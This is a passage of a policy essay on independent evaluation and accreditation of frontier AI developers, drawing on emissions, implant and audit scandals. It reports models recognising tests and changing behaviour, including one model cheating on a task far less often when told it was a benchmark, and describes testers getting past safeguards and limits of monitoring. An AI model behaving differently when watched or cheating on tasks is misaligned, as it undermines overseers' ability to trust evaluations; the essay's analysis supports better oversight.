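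Medical device makers shopped for regulators across continents. Cohen and Billingsley (2011), in *Europeans are left to their own devices*, found industry reports praising Europe for its quicker approvals. ICIJ's *How lobbying blocked European safety checks for dangerous medical implants* describes a German winery manager who received an American company's all-metal hip in 2005, before American regulators had cleared it. Europe had certified the hip in 2003 without clinical evidence, because the company argued that it resembled hips already on sale. A company may have good reasons to prefer a fast regulator, and patients sometimes benefit from getting a device early. But it can be hard to tell a fast regulator from a lenient one until the device has been in use for years.

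Until the diesel scandal of 2015, a carmaker could apply to any national approval authority in the European Union, and its approval was valid in every member state. The carmaker also chose and paid the technical service, the laboratory that ran or witnessed the tests. Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to detect the official test and to control their emissions properly only during the test. It sold about 8.5 million of them in Europe. American regulators, not European ones, exposed the fraud after university researchers measured emissions on the road.

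It isn't clear that regulator shopping had much to do with the Volkswagen case. Volkswagen got many of its approvals from Germany, its home country, and its software would have fooled any European authority, however strict, that relied on the same laboratory test. A government's reluctance to embarrass a national champion is closer to capture than to shopping.

Fiat's emissions case is the clearest example of what goes wrong when authorities must accept each other's approvals. In 2016 German officials reported that some Fiat models shut down their exhaust cleaning after about 22 minutes, when the official test took about 20. Italy had approved the cars and insisted that they were legal. Germany took a stricter view but could do little about it, because only Italy could withdraw the approval. The rules have since changed to let the European Commission test cars and fine manufacturers itself.

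### What PIP shows about capture

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone, and hundreds of thousands of women received them. TÜV Rheinland, a large German certifier that PIP had hired, approved the company's quality system from 1997 until French health inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010. TÜV Rheinland's staff visited regularly, but PIP knew when they were coming and hid the industrial silicone.

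Women with the implants sued TÜV, and the courts took years to disagree:

- In France, a commercial court held TÜV liable in 2013, and an appeal court reversed the decision in 2015. The country's highest civil court set that reversal aside in 2018, and in 2021 an appeal court in Paris found that TÜV had been negligent.
- The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits, test the devices or inspect business records. If it had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements, however, it had to take all the steps necessary to find out.
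- Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected one patient's claim later in 2017, but ruled in 2020 that a certifier could in principle owe damages to patients.

The PIP case is often used as the standard example of a captured certifier, but it is weaker evidence of capture than it looks. TÜV said that PIP had deceived it, and the courts did not find that TÜV had taken part in the fraud. But PIP bought far too little approved gel for the number of implants it sold, and anyone who compared the two in its records would have seen this. TÜV may have failed to look because it had grown comfortable with a paying client or because the law required so little of it, and the known facts fit either explanation.

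That ambiguity is typical, because a captured checker and an honest one with a good client both file favourable reports. Telling them apart usually requires comparing the checker's results with those of another who has no such ties, as the bank study did. The PIP litigation also gives reason to doubt that lawsuits will keep AI evaluators careful. The Paris ruling came 11 years after the fraud came to light, and a small evaluator might not exist for that long.

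### Capture without a fee

**Staff move between checkers and the companies they check.** A tester who hopes to work for Larkfield may not want to annoy it. In *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (2016), Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia found that credit analysts inflated the ratings of companies that later hired them. But Kempf, in *The Job Rating Game* (2020), found that investment banks tended to hire the more accurate analysts, and that analysts became more accurate when they had better prospects of such a job. Agarwal and colleagues found no evidence that job prospects explained the leniency of state bank supervisors. So a future employer can reward either favours or good work, presumably depending on whether it wants the tester to keep quiet about problems or wants to hire someone skilled.

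In frontier AI, movement from developers to evaluators is hard to avoid, because developers employ many of the people who understand the models. Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, note that METR's founder, Beth Barnes, and Paul Christiano, who founded the centre from which METR grew, had both worked at OpenAI. That tells us little about whether they favour or oppose the company, since people also leave companies because they disagree with them. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction. These would be a serious drawback in a field this small, which would lose each qualified person's work while they waited.

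**Former employees may own shares.** If one of the evaluator's senior testers used to work at Larkfield and still has $2 million of its stock, a bad report that delayed a release and knocked 5% off the share price would cost the tester $100,000. Assigning evaluators at random and paying them from a pooled fund would not change that sum. The remedy is to make testers sell the shares or stay off the evaluation, but shares in a private company can be difficult to sell. Readers should at least be told about the shares, and Brundage and colleagues would make disclosure of financial relationships compulsory.

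**Some evaluators depend on continued access, even if they take no fee.** Larkfield can put pressure on them without making a threat, by answering emails slowly or giving the next early model to somebody else. An evaluator might then soften a few sentences to protect work that it sincerely believes is important. The pressure is especially awkward for non-profits, whose staff can tell themselves that they are making concessions for the sake of safety.

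**Evaluators and developers can share an outlook.** Evaluators and developers' safety teams read the same papers and often know each other socially. If both consider a risk far-fetched, neither will test for it, and each will take the other's silence as confirmation. This can happen even when the evaluator is sincere and sharply criticises the developer over risks that worry them both. A second evaluator trained in a different field would probably help more than a change of payer. Evaluators can also grow too familiar with a client over the years, and the usual remedy for this is rotation.

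### The case for competing private regulators

Several influential proposals would nevertheless rely on competition among private checkers. The most developed is the "regulatory market" of Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, who works at Anthropic and so for a company that would have to buy the service. The argument goes like this:

1. Governments can't write good technical rules for AI, because they lack the expertise and the technology changes too fast.
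2. Companies can, but nobody elected them to decide how much risk the public should bear.
3. So a government should decide on the outcomes it wants, such as a maximum accident rate, and license private regulators that can show they achieve them.
4. Each AI company must buy the services of a licensed regulator, but may choose which one, and may switch.
5. The regulators compete on cost and efficiency. They don't compete on strictness, because any that misses the government's targets will lose its licence.
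6. The prospect of profit draws investors and engineers into building better ways to oversee AI.

Dean Ball, a policy writer, has argued for a version that he compares to bank supervision, and the non-profit Fathom has turned it into model legislation. Fathom's term for the private regulators is independent verification organisations (IVOs). Its *Independent Oversight Marketplace for AI* says the result is a "race to the top", because certified developers gain an advantage over competitors.

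The sixth step is the best part of the argument. Evaluation needs money and talent. Governments and donors have supplied far less of both than goes into AI development, and a guaranteed market would attract more. Hadfield and Clark also expect oversight to become easier, since a government could watch five or ten regulators instead of perhaps a thousand companies, and rival regulators would have an incentive to report each other for cheating. Rivals do expose each other in some markets. For example, companies that tested their competitors' refrigerators helped to expose false Energy Star claims.

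There is also evidence that competition can make companies behave better. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are Corporate Misdeeds Deterred by Market Competition?* (2023) reports that companies guilty of misconduct later did worse in the market, but only if they had serious competitors. It also reports that companies under competitive pressure spent more on safety and had fewer injuries. *Competition and Misconduct* (Thanassoulis, 2023) uses a theoretical model to show that competition doesn't necessarily sustain misconduct, for instance when firms respond to new rivals by specialising.

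Whether this carries over depends on what the customers want. Competition punishes a restaurant that poisons people because its customers go elsewhere. But a driver with a polluting car wants a garage that will pass it, and the people who breathe the exhaust aren't the garage's customers. In a regulatory market, the AI developer is the customer. It may well want a strict regulator if its own buyers demand one and can tell strict from lax. A developer whose filter fails in six hours, a week before release, is more like the driver who wants to pass.

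### Can a licence stop the race?

The case for regulatory markets therefore depends on the fifth step. New York's garages are a fair test of it. They had licences, a government-defined standard, regular audits and a real risk of losing the licence, yet competition still made them more lenient. A defender could fairly answer that the effect was small and almost vanished where cheating was hard. Regulatory markets might then work if the government can measure outcomes precisely.

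A government could judge private regulators of self-driving cars by outcomes, because it will notice if the cars under one regulator crash twice as often as the rest. For AI and biological weapons, Hadfield and Clark suggest a licence standard that requires the regulator's work to warrant "high confidence" that a model can't help non-state attackers, with a group of experts to judge what that means. But these attacks are so rare that their absence is weak evidence of a regulator's effectiveness, so the experts would have to judge its methods instead. That may be worth doing, but the licence would no longer be based on outcomes, and it would require the government expertise that the scheme was meant to make unnecessary.

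A government could recover some of the lost information by running a test like the reporters' fictitious hip. Officials could plant a weakness in a model, give the model to every licensed regulator, and see which regulators found it. Hadfield and Clark propose something similar for drones, with officials trying to break into systems that a private regulator has approved. The planted cases would have to be hard to tell from ordinary work, or regulators would try harder on them.

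Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that the small number of developers is another difficulty, because a competitive market of regulators would be hard to sustain with only two or three companies to regulate. If five licensed regulators served the six companies that signed the White House accord, the average regulator would have barely more than one client. Each regulator must be at risk of losing clients for the market to spur investment, but that risk also gives them a reason to be lenient.

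Hadfield and Clark cite the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis and the FAA's supervision of Boeing as examples of what can go wrong. They blame both on governments that failed to oversee their intermediaries, and they acknowledge that their model can't make up for a lack of political will. This concedes a lot, because a government with the will, money and experts to catch a lax private regulator could also assign regulators to developers, and the regulators would then compete to satisfy the government.

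Fathom has moved some way towards this view. It argued in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* (June 2026) that checks for catastrophic risks should be compulsory, and that a competitive marketplace suits voluntary certification better than compulsory certification. It also criticised an OpenAI proposal that would let developers hire their own auditors instead of using government-licensed evaluators subject to conflict-of-interest rules. But even a voluntary certificate can do harm if it gives a developer legal protection, because a certificate from the most lenient IVO would give as much protection as one from the strictest.

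If several governments license IVOs, developers could shop among regulators as well as certifiers. AI Frontiers reports that a bill in Congress would make the largest developers hire federally licensed IVOs, while Connecticut has authorised a pilot with up to five IVOs, whose certificates would help a developer in court. Developers have little reason to shop between states so far, because a Connecticut certificate carries no special weight in Texas. Fathom, however, wants each state to run its own licensing and to recognise the standards and outcomes of the others, as states do with driving licences. That would spare developers a lot of duplicated work, but they could seek certification wherever the IVOs were easiest to please, whereas drivers must get their licence in the state where they live. Without a common minimum standard, and a way for one state to reject another's certificate, states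 could have to accept certificates they doubt, as Germany did with the Fiats.

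## What independence cannot supply: access and valid tests

Even if Larkfield couldn't choose its evaluators, shop for a better report or offer them jobs, and none of them owned its shares, they could still miss the hole in the filter. Their favourable report would then be honest but wrong, and it might do more harm than Larkfield's own system card because more people would believe it.

Suppose, for illustration, that one filter in five has a serious hole, and the evaluators' tests find such a hole half the time. After a clean report, the chance that Larkfield's filter has a hole falls from 20% to about 11%. But a hospital that assumes the tests find 95% of holes will put the chance at about 1%, and may drop its own precautions. It would have kept them if it had only Larkfield's word and gave that no weight.

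Something like this may already have happened with hiring software. New York City passed a law in 2021 requiring audits of AI hiring tools, but its scope was apparently too narrow to change employers' behaviour much, according to CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*. CDT warns that a badly built system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than it protects people.

This objection could hold even if no one is corrupt. It assumes that outsiders see too little, that their tests can't establish that a model is safe, and that developers will always be ahead of them.

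### What each kind of access can reveal

If Larkfield's model refuses to answer any of 100 questions about biological weapons, an evaluator using the public interface can't tell whether it could answer them without its safeguards. This matters because someone may later find a way around the safeguards, or steal the model and remove them. Testing the public version also happens too late to affect the release, and usage limits may stop the evaluator from collecting enough answers for a reliable result.

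An evaluator can learn more from a version of the model that Larkfield hasn't trained to refuse, with the filters switched off. If that version answers 80 of the 100 questions well, the public is relying entirely on the safeguards. The evaluator can also learn from the model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before answering, because it may show whether the model is refusing or doesn't know the answer.

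All of this is still "black-box" testing, in which the evaluator sees only what goes into the model and what comes out. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* distinguishes it from two deeper kinds of access:

- **Grey-box** access gives a partial view of the model's internals, such as the probability it assigns to each possible next word.
- **White-box** access covers everything inside the model, including its weights, and lets the evaluator train the model further to see what a thief could make of it.

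If a model gives a dangerous one-word answer once in 1,000 tries, an evaluator who collects 100 answers has about a 90% chance of never seeing it. With access to the model's output probabilities, the evaluator could see the probability of that answer directly.

Even white-box access to a model reveals little about its developer. Evaluators won't learn from it that the developer uses a riskier model internally or guards a server poorly. Brundage and colleagues describe two more ways a correct finding about a model can mislead: the developer may loosen a filter or connect the model to new tools, and components that each pass their own test may be dangerous in combination.

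To catch such problems, an auditor needs incident reports, records of decisions, accounts of how the company used its computing power, and someone to explain them. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than one with none. He thinks auditors primarily need access to people, but he also worries that auditors who share an office and Friday drinks with the staff will find it hard to criticise them.

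If a developer refuses access, the auditor has to decide what to assume. Assuming the best rewards companies for hiding bad news. Assuming the worst avoids that, but it can make the assessment inaccurate. Buck Shlegeris cites AI Lab Watch, a website that initially marked Google down on security because Google had disclosed little about its practices. Some people at Google DeepMind then found the site less credible. Brundage and colleagues would have auditors draw an adverse conclusion when a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors can. They would also have a fair process for settling disputes.

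### The four AI Assurance Levels

Readers usually can't tell how deeply an auditor looked. Brundage and colleagues, several of whom work at AVERI, therefore propose that every audit state one of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

| Level | Time and access | Could detect | Could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months. Queries to several versions of a model, with filters on and off, and a few private documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that take skill to bring out; gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
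| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least. Part of the model's internals, samples of logs, decision records and staff interviews | Sloppy practice; cherry-picked test results; broken policies in the areas sampled | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years. Full access to all models, continuous monitoring and authority to examine anything | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself; tampered hardware |
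| AAL-4, very high | Continuous. Several separate teams, surprise inspections, tamper-evident logs and checks on hardware | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

A higher level means more confidence in the auditor's conclusion, even if that conclusion is that the company is dangerously careless. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026 they thought AAL-2 would be feasible by the middle of the year. They hoped for AAL-3 in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if serious investment began soon. They very loosely estimate the cost at $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the top two levels.

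The table's entries are expert judgements about what an audit could detect. Nobody has measured, for example, how often an AAL-2 audit catches cherry-picking. Real audits may also not fit the scheme neatly. METR's staff at Anthropic have employee-like access, well beyond AAL-1, but they published their first big result within weeks, whereas AAL-2 calls for months.

Under this scheme, auditors at AAL-1 accept most of what the company tells them without checking it, so even an independent auditor could unknowingly pass on a developer's false statement. Brundage and colleagues require funding from someone other than the audited company only at AAL-3. Below that level, weak access may limit an audit as much as the company's payment does.

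### What deep access costs

Developers have good reason to worry about giving outsiders this much access. In February 2023 Meta sent LLaMA, a language model still under development, to approved researchers, and the complete model ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Even partial access can reveal secrets, since an outsider can sometimes work out a model's size and design from the probabilities it assigns to words.

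Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) consulted 39 experts for *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a paper for the British defence think tank RUSI, and rated each kind of access against dangers such as theft, tampering and stolen passwords. They rated permission to change a model's internals as the most dangerous, because an intruder who gained it could remove safeguards or plant a hidden flaw. Permission to read the internals carries a high risk of theft. Ordinary queries carry a medium risk of theft, because a rival can train a copycat model on the answers. Allowing only black-box testing, which relies on such queries, therefore reduces a developer's risk but does not remove it.

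Much of the remedy is ordinary computer security. The developer gives each evaluator only the data the test requires, logs their activity, and sets their accounts to expire automatically. Evaluators use hardware login keys, accept vetting and report any breach. For deeper tests, the developer can keep the weights on its own machines and let evaluators send instructions through a controlled interface, so nobody outside the company holds a copy. If Meta had done this in 2023, the researchers would have had no model files to leak.

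Evaluators have secrets too, especially their test questions, so a secure test environment should also keep the developer from watching. One way to protect both sides is a secure enclave, a sealed area of a computer chip where the test can run on the model without either owner reading the other's files. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) have tried this, but only on small systems that weren't in commercial use, according to Brundage and colleagues.

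Hurel and colleagues argue against blanket restrictions, even though Google, which has models of its own to protect, supported their RUSI project. They admit that some of the threats are hypothetical, and their real examples mostly don't involve evaluators. The evidence therefore supports controlling how outsiders get deep access much better than it supports refusing it. The controls are still a burden, because a developer's staff must set them up and supervise them, and a small non-profit has to meet security standards designed to keep out foreign intelligence services.

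### Why a clean test doesn't prove that an ability is absent

A model that breaks into a test network once has the ability to do so, but a model that fails may have been given poor instructions, the wrong tools or too little time. Evaluators call the work of getting a model to show what it can do "elicitation", and a failed test always reflects the elicitation as well as the model.

Even if 300 independent attempts to get past a filter all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 1% (statisticians divide 3 by the number of attempts to get a 95% upper confidence limit). At that rate, attackers who made 10,000 similar attempts would succeed about 100 times. The calculation also applies only to attacks like the ones the evaluators tried, and the most worrying attackers are those who think of different ones.

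UK AISI's testers have found a way round the safeguards of every system they tested, according to *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. Finding a general method of doing so took them minutes with older models and hours with newer ones. That is progress, but a team that stopped after the first hour could have reported that a newer model's safeguards held. UK AISI and Apollo had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025.

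Tests can also be broken. UK AISI, which has no fee at stake, once misconfigured a hacking test, making it impossible for any model to solve. If nobody had noticed, the model's failure might have seemed reassuring.

### Models that recognise tests

Frontier models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, and some then behave differently. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic reported signs that this recognition had affected the model's choices in over two-fifths of its automated audits, compared with about a third for earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) criticises the card for giving almost no estimate of how the behaviour changed, or in which direction. The criticism is fair, because readers can't correct for a distortion if they know only that it exists.

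An outside experiment gives a rough idea of how large the effect can be. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that it could complete by cheating. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The same line made little difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1 (57% against 53%). peralice did the work in a couple of days, calls it very tentative, and made this comparison in only one test environment.

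The distortion can also make a model look worse than it is. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' behaviour in OpenAI's safety tests with their behaviour in similar real situations. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for changed the results substantially. The correct purpose and a false one shifted the results in opposite directions. This may explain why peralice's single line, which mentioned both the test and what it measured, had such an effect.

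Even the tester's identity can affect a model's answers. Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, kept the tasks the same and changed who the model was supposedly talking to. The effects were small on average, but models gave more cautious answers when the person appeared to work for an AI company. Older models' reasoning sometimes included mentions of this, but newer models' reasoning no longer does. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that the field doesn't really know how to solve the problem.

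Experts interviewed for UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* (May 2026) were divided on whether a staged temptation to misbehave gives meaningful evidence about a model. UK AISI concluded that existing oversight methods largely worked for the models of the day but rested on foundations that were likely to erode. By December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of those foundations were weakening, some faster than UK AISI had expected.

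A model can recognise a developer's own tests too, but the developer has the advantage of records showing how people really use the model. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes monitoring during training and real use, as well as fixed tests and adversarial audits. An outsider without those records couldn't have made Hsu and Arnesen's comparison. So as tests become less reliable, outside evaluators will need more access to the company to do the same job.

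### Can outside auditors keep up?

Dario Amodei proposed in September 2026 that evaluators should work inside AI companies, partly so that they could confirm that a company really was slowing down. Chiodo called this "extremely naive". He thinks an audit team needs a counterpart for every role in the development team, because it can't audit work that none of its members understand. Developers already employ many of the people who could serve on such a team. They also have more computing power than any evaluator and can study a model for months before outsiders see it.

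Checking work is often easier than doing it, and an auditor can examine a sample, so a company with thousands of staff may not need the enormous audit that Chiodo's argument implies. METR, a small organisation, faulted Anthropic's February risk report without training a frontier model itself. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a lead auditor could hire specialists in biology or security as needed, and automate as much routine testing as possible.

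Small teams have more trouble with volume. UK AISI, among the best-resourced of the outside testers, assessed 30 models in its first two years or so. Developers change their products constantly, and a report can become misleading within days or weeks of publication. Brundage and colleagues would match the frequency of each check to the speed of what it covers:

- A deep review of the company's management and safety culture once or twice a year.
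- A new review after each major release or serious incident.
- Automatic monitoring of filters and settings, which can change at any hour.

Each finding would list the conditions under which it held, and would lapse when they changed. If Larkfield loosened its filter, its favourable report would stop being valid the same day. This wouldn't make the auditors faster, but readers would know when a report was out of date.

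Chiodo would also sample what a model does when it doesn't suspect that anyone is watching. Steinhardt objects that sampling real use doesn't let anyone anticipate new problems. Both points seem right, because real use shows how a model normally behaves, but only a deliberate test can look for a danger that hasn't appeared yet.

### Who has to prove what?

Some campaigners against superintelligence think that outside evaluation, as it now works, is harmful. Leading experts have warned that AI could cause human extinction, so the campaigners believe a company should have to show that its work is safe before continuing. Evaluators instead let the company continue unless someone shows that a particular model is dangerous. Since a clean test can't prove safety, the public bears the risk whenever the evidence is unclear. The campaigners add that evaluation gives developers good publicity and uses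 up money and talent that could have gone into campaigning for laws.

The main reply is that evaluators don't decide who has the burden of proof. Given the same report that forty hours of attacks on Larkfield's filter all failed, one law might allow the release and another might demand stronger evidence. A law that made developers prove safety would also need more evaluators. Since a poisonous medicine killed more than 100 people in 1937, American drug makers have had to get approval before selling a new drug, and they support their applications with trials that somebody has to run. Legislators may be more willing to require a test that people already know how to perform.

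The claim that evaluation crowds out campaigning is hard to check. Some donors to evaluation might have funded campaigns instead, but others wouldn't have. Without evaluators, companies would probably have kept releasing models supported only by their own claims.

The campaigners are right that, without such a law, a developer that can release whatever it likes will treat a clean report as permission, even if the evaluators wrote only that they had found no evidence of danger in three weeks. Assuming the worst when a company withholds evidence would shift some of the burden of proof back to the developer. So would asking the developer for a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe, which an outsider then tries to refute. But if the law demanded certainty, no test could satisfy it and the rule would amount to a ban. Some of the campaigners would welcome a ban,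 but they would then be arguing about whether to build these models at all, and the choice of evaluator would hardly matter.

### Which failures independence addresses

If Larkfield's evaluators find the hole, their independence matters a great deal. A firm that feared losing Larkfield's business might conceal the hole, report selectively or soften the wording. Evaluators with nothing to gain from Larkfield have much less reason to do so, if they can also publish without its permission.

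The testers' independence doesn't help if they never find the hole. They may have had no way to test uploaded files, or only three days when they needed three weeks, or the model may have behaved better because it detected the test. Independence also doesn't stop Larkfield from hiding things from them. To prevent that, they need a right to see its records and the expertise to understand them. Larkfield might even be more open with a firm it chose itself, as bond issuers may have been with the rating agencies they paid.

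Larkfield's own testers can also run a bad test or miss an unusual attack, and they have a conflict of interest. The limits of testing are therefore a weak reason to return to self-declaration and a better reason to make every report, in-house or outside, include an estimate of how likely its tests were to find a problem. Planted weaknesses, which could help a government catch a lax private regulator, could also provide that estimate. If the hospital had known that the tests find only about half of all holes, it could have calculated the 11% itself and kept its precautions.

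## Accreditation: checking the checkers

The hospital that buys Larkfield's model can't find out whether the evaluators catch half of all holes or nearly all. Shea Brown, who runs the AI assurance firm BABL AI, says in Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* that he feels bad for clients because they can't tell whether a firm is equipped for the work. In older industries, a client can look up whether an accreditor has approved a laboratory.

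### From the laboratory to the government

A laboratory tests a toaster, and a certifier uses the results to issue a certificate. An accreditor examines both, and other accreditors or a government department examine the accreditor. Only voters and courts examine the government, so the chain ends with someone the public has to trust. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* warns that recent Supreme Court decisions have exposed American agencies to more partisan influence. It would still put a federal clearinghouse in charge of accrediting AI auditors, which suggests there are few alternatives.

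If Larkfield's evaluator applied for accreditation, the accreditor would look at:

- **Competence.** Do the staff have the right training and experience? The accreditor may watch them run a test.
- **Procedures.** Is there a written method, and does a second person review the results?
- **Impartiality.** Who owns the firm, who pays it, and can the person who sold the contract influence the findings?
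- **Records.** The accreditor might pick an old report and try to trace each conclusion back to the transcripts of the attacks.

Accreditation normally covers a stated kind of work, so approval for hacking tests wouldn't extend to biology tests. The accreditor reassesses the evaluator periodically and can suspend or withdraw approval. Partnership on AI's *Building Justified Trust in AI Assurers* proposes adding a public register, a complaints process and published disciplinary decisions.

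### Good procedures and right answers

An evaluator could satisfy the accreditor on all of these points and still miss half the flaws. Kalkar and colleagues point out that showing an evaluator can apply a method properly doesn't establish that the method can support the conclusion.

Before 2002, America's large accounting firms reviewed one another's quality controls. Deloitte released a clean report on Arthur Andersen within weeks of Enron's bankruptcy. Andersen had extensive procedures, but they didn't produce honest audits of Enron.

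In many established fields, laboratories also have to take proficiency tests. For example, an organiser sends dozens of laboratories identical bottles of water containing a known amount of lead, and compares their answers. The Houston Forensic Science Center goes further and mixes made-up cases into its analysts' ordinary work, so they don't know which cases are tests.

The hospital needs to know how accurate the evaluators are more than whether someone approved their procedures. If a certificate covers only procedures, evaluators who find half of all holes could hold the same one as evaluators who find 95%. Measuring accuracy also catches errors whatever their cause. Gujarat's backchecks exposed false readings without anyone having to work out which auditors were corrupt and which were lazy.

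Procedures still matter, partly because evaluators have no client to please in an ordinary proficiency test. An evaluator might find every hole in such a test and then soften its report to Larkfield.

### One accreditor per country

Under EU Regulation 765/2008, which has applied since 2010, each member state may have only one national accreditor. Several of the rules make it harder to shop for a lenient one:

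- A laboratory or certifier must normally apply to the accreditor in its own country.
- The accreditor can't make a profit, or compete with accreditors in other countries.
- It can't sell testing, certification or consultancy, or own shares in a company that does.
- The people who assess an applicant can't also make the final decision.

National accreditors also review each other. Every few years, a team from other countries visits each one, reads its files and watches it assess a laboratory or certifier. If the accreditor passes, authorities throughout the EU must accept its accreditations as equivalent to their own country's. Germany could do little about Italy's approval of the Fiats, but this system at least lets each country inspect the others' accreditors.

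The regulation clearly made it harder to shop around for an accreditor. Germany, for example, merged several accreditors into one. Evidence that laboratories or certifiers became more accurate is much harder to find, because nobody seems to have measured their error rates before and after the change. The reviews of accreditors also resemble Deloitte's review of Andersen. The reviewers come from other accreditors that will be reviewed in the same way, and they mostly examine how an accreditor works, not how often the laboratories it approved get correct results.

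The regulation also has a gap, because a government that has to designate certifiers under EU product law can vouch for them itself instead of using the accreditor, provided it shows other countries its evidence.

### Device certifiers after the reform of 2017

After the PIP scandal, the EU stopped leaving each country to judge its own medical device certifiers. From 2013, experts from the European Commission and other countries joined the assessments. A regulation of 2017 then made every certifier apply again from scratch:

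1. The certifier applies to the authority in its own country, which reviews the application.
2. The Commission appoints a joint team, normally one expert of its own and two from other countries.
3. The team and the national authority inspect the certifier together, and the certifier has to correct the faults they find.
4. The team and a committee of national authorities give their opinions before the home authority makes its decision. Other countries can object.

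The authority then monitors the certifier every year and repeats the full assessment every few years. It must also review a sample of the certifier's finished work, including its judgements of manufacturers' clinical evidence. With a careful review, the authority might notice that a certifier had accepted something like the reporters' fictitious hip.

More than 70 certifiers were operating in 2012. Britain designated the first one under the new rules in January 2019, about 14 months after applications opened. Only about 20 had been designated when the rules took full effect in May 2021, and about 50 by 2025. Manufacturers needed new certificates for thousands of devices already on sale. By October 2022 they had submitted 8,120 applications and received 1,990 certificates, each of which commonly took 13 to 18 months. In 2023 the EU postponed the deadlines from 2024 to the end of 2027 or 2028,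 depending on the device's risk, because hospitals might otherwise have run short of devices.

Some certifiers never applied, and British ones dropped out because of Brexit, so the smaller number doesn't prove that the reform weeded out the bad ones. The delays came partly from the shortage of certifiers and partly from the same regulation's demand for more clinical evidence from manufacturers. That demand also makes it hard to tell whether joint assessments have made implants safer, and no good study shows that they have. There is much stronger evidence that joint assessments slowed the process.

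Frontier AI has only four specialised private evaluators, so it could run into the same problem much faster. If an accreditor took 14 months to approve the first of them, developers would have to either wait or release several generations of models without an accredited report.

### Inspecting finished audits

The American audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), spends more of its time on completed work. Congress created it in 2002, after Enron and other scandals. It is a private non-profit, but the Securities and Exchange Commission appoints its board and approves its budget and standards. A firm must register with the PCAOB before auditing a company listed in the United States.

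The PCAOB inspects firms with more than 100 such clients every year and the others at least once every three years. Its inspectors choose some audits because they look risky and others at random. They read the auditor's working papers, question the staff, and assess whether the auditor gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. In 2024 they found too little evidence in 39% of the audits they reviewed, down from 46% in 2023. For the four largest firms the figure fell from 26% to 20%.

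An auditor can approve accurate accounts on too little evidence, and inspectors deliberately look for trouble, so these rates don't mean that 39% of companies published false accounts. The rates can also change because inspectors become stricter or choose different audits. Investors can still read which audit firms did poorly and what they got wrong, but criticism of a firm's general quality controls stays secret unless the firm fails to fix the problem within a year.

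Most of the PCAOB's money comes from a compulsory fee on listed companies and brokers. Kalkar and colleagues note that companies face legal action if they don't pay. An auditor therefore can't punish the PCAOB for an unfavorable inspection by withholding money. But companies still choose and pay their own auditors, so the conflict of interest the PCAOB was created to police remains.

The evidence of improvement is better here than for either European system. Some countries refused to let PCAOB inspectors in, so Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, could compare foreign auditors who could face an inspection with others who couldn't. The auditors open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report weaknesses in its financial controls. Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2020), in *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, found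 that share prices responded more strongly to surprises in companies' earnings once their auditors came under the inspection regime. Investors apparently trusted the figures more. Their trust could have been misplaced, but together with Lamoreaux's results it is fairly good evidence that inspections improved audits as well as their reputation.

Inspection also drove firms away. In *The effect of SOX on small auditor exits and audit quality*, DeFond and Lennox (2011) found that more than 600 small audit firms left the market after the 2002 law, and that those firms tended to do worse work than those that stayed. Losing firms does less harm in a market with thousands of auditors than in one with four.

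Inspectors can also be compromised. KPMG, one of the four largest audit firms, hired people from the PCAOB and obtained confidential lists of the audits that inspectors planned to examine. Its staff then improved the paperwork for those audits. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. An AI evaluator that knew which of its reports an accreditor would check could do the same.

### A checklist that evaluators fill in themselves

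Kalkar and colleagues write that there are no criteria or institutions for accrediting AI evaluators. *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (2024) proposed a European body that would vet evaluators and audit their methods and results. So far, governments have mostly offered guidance, such as the *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the EU.

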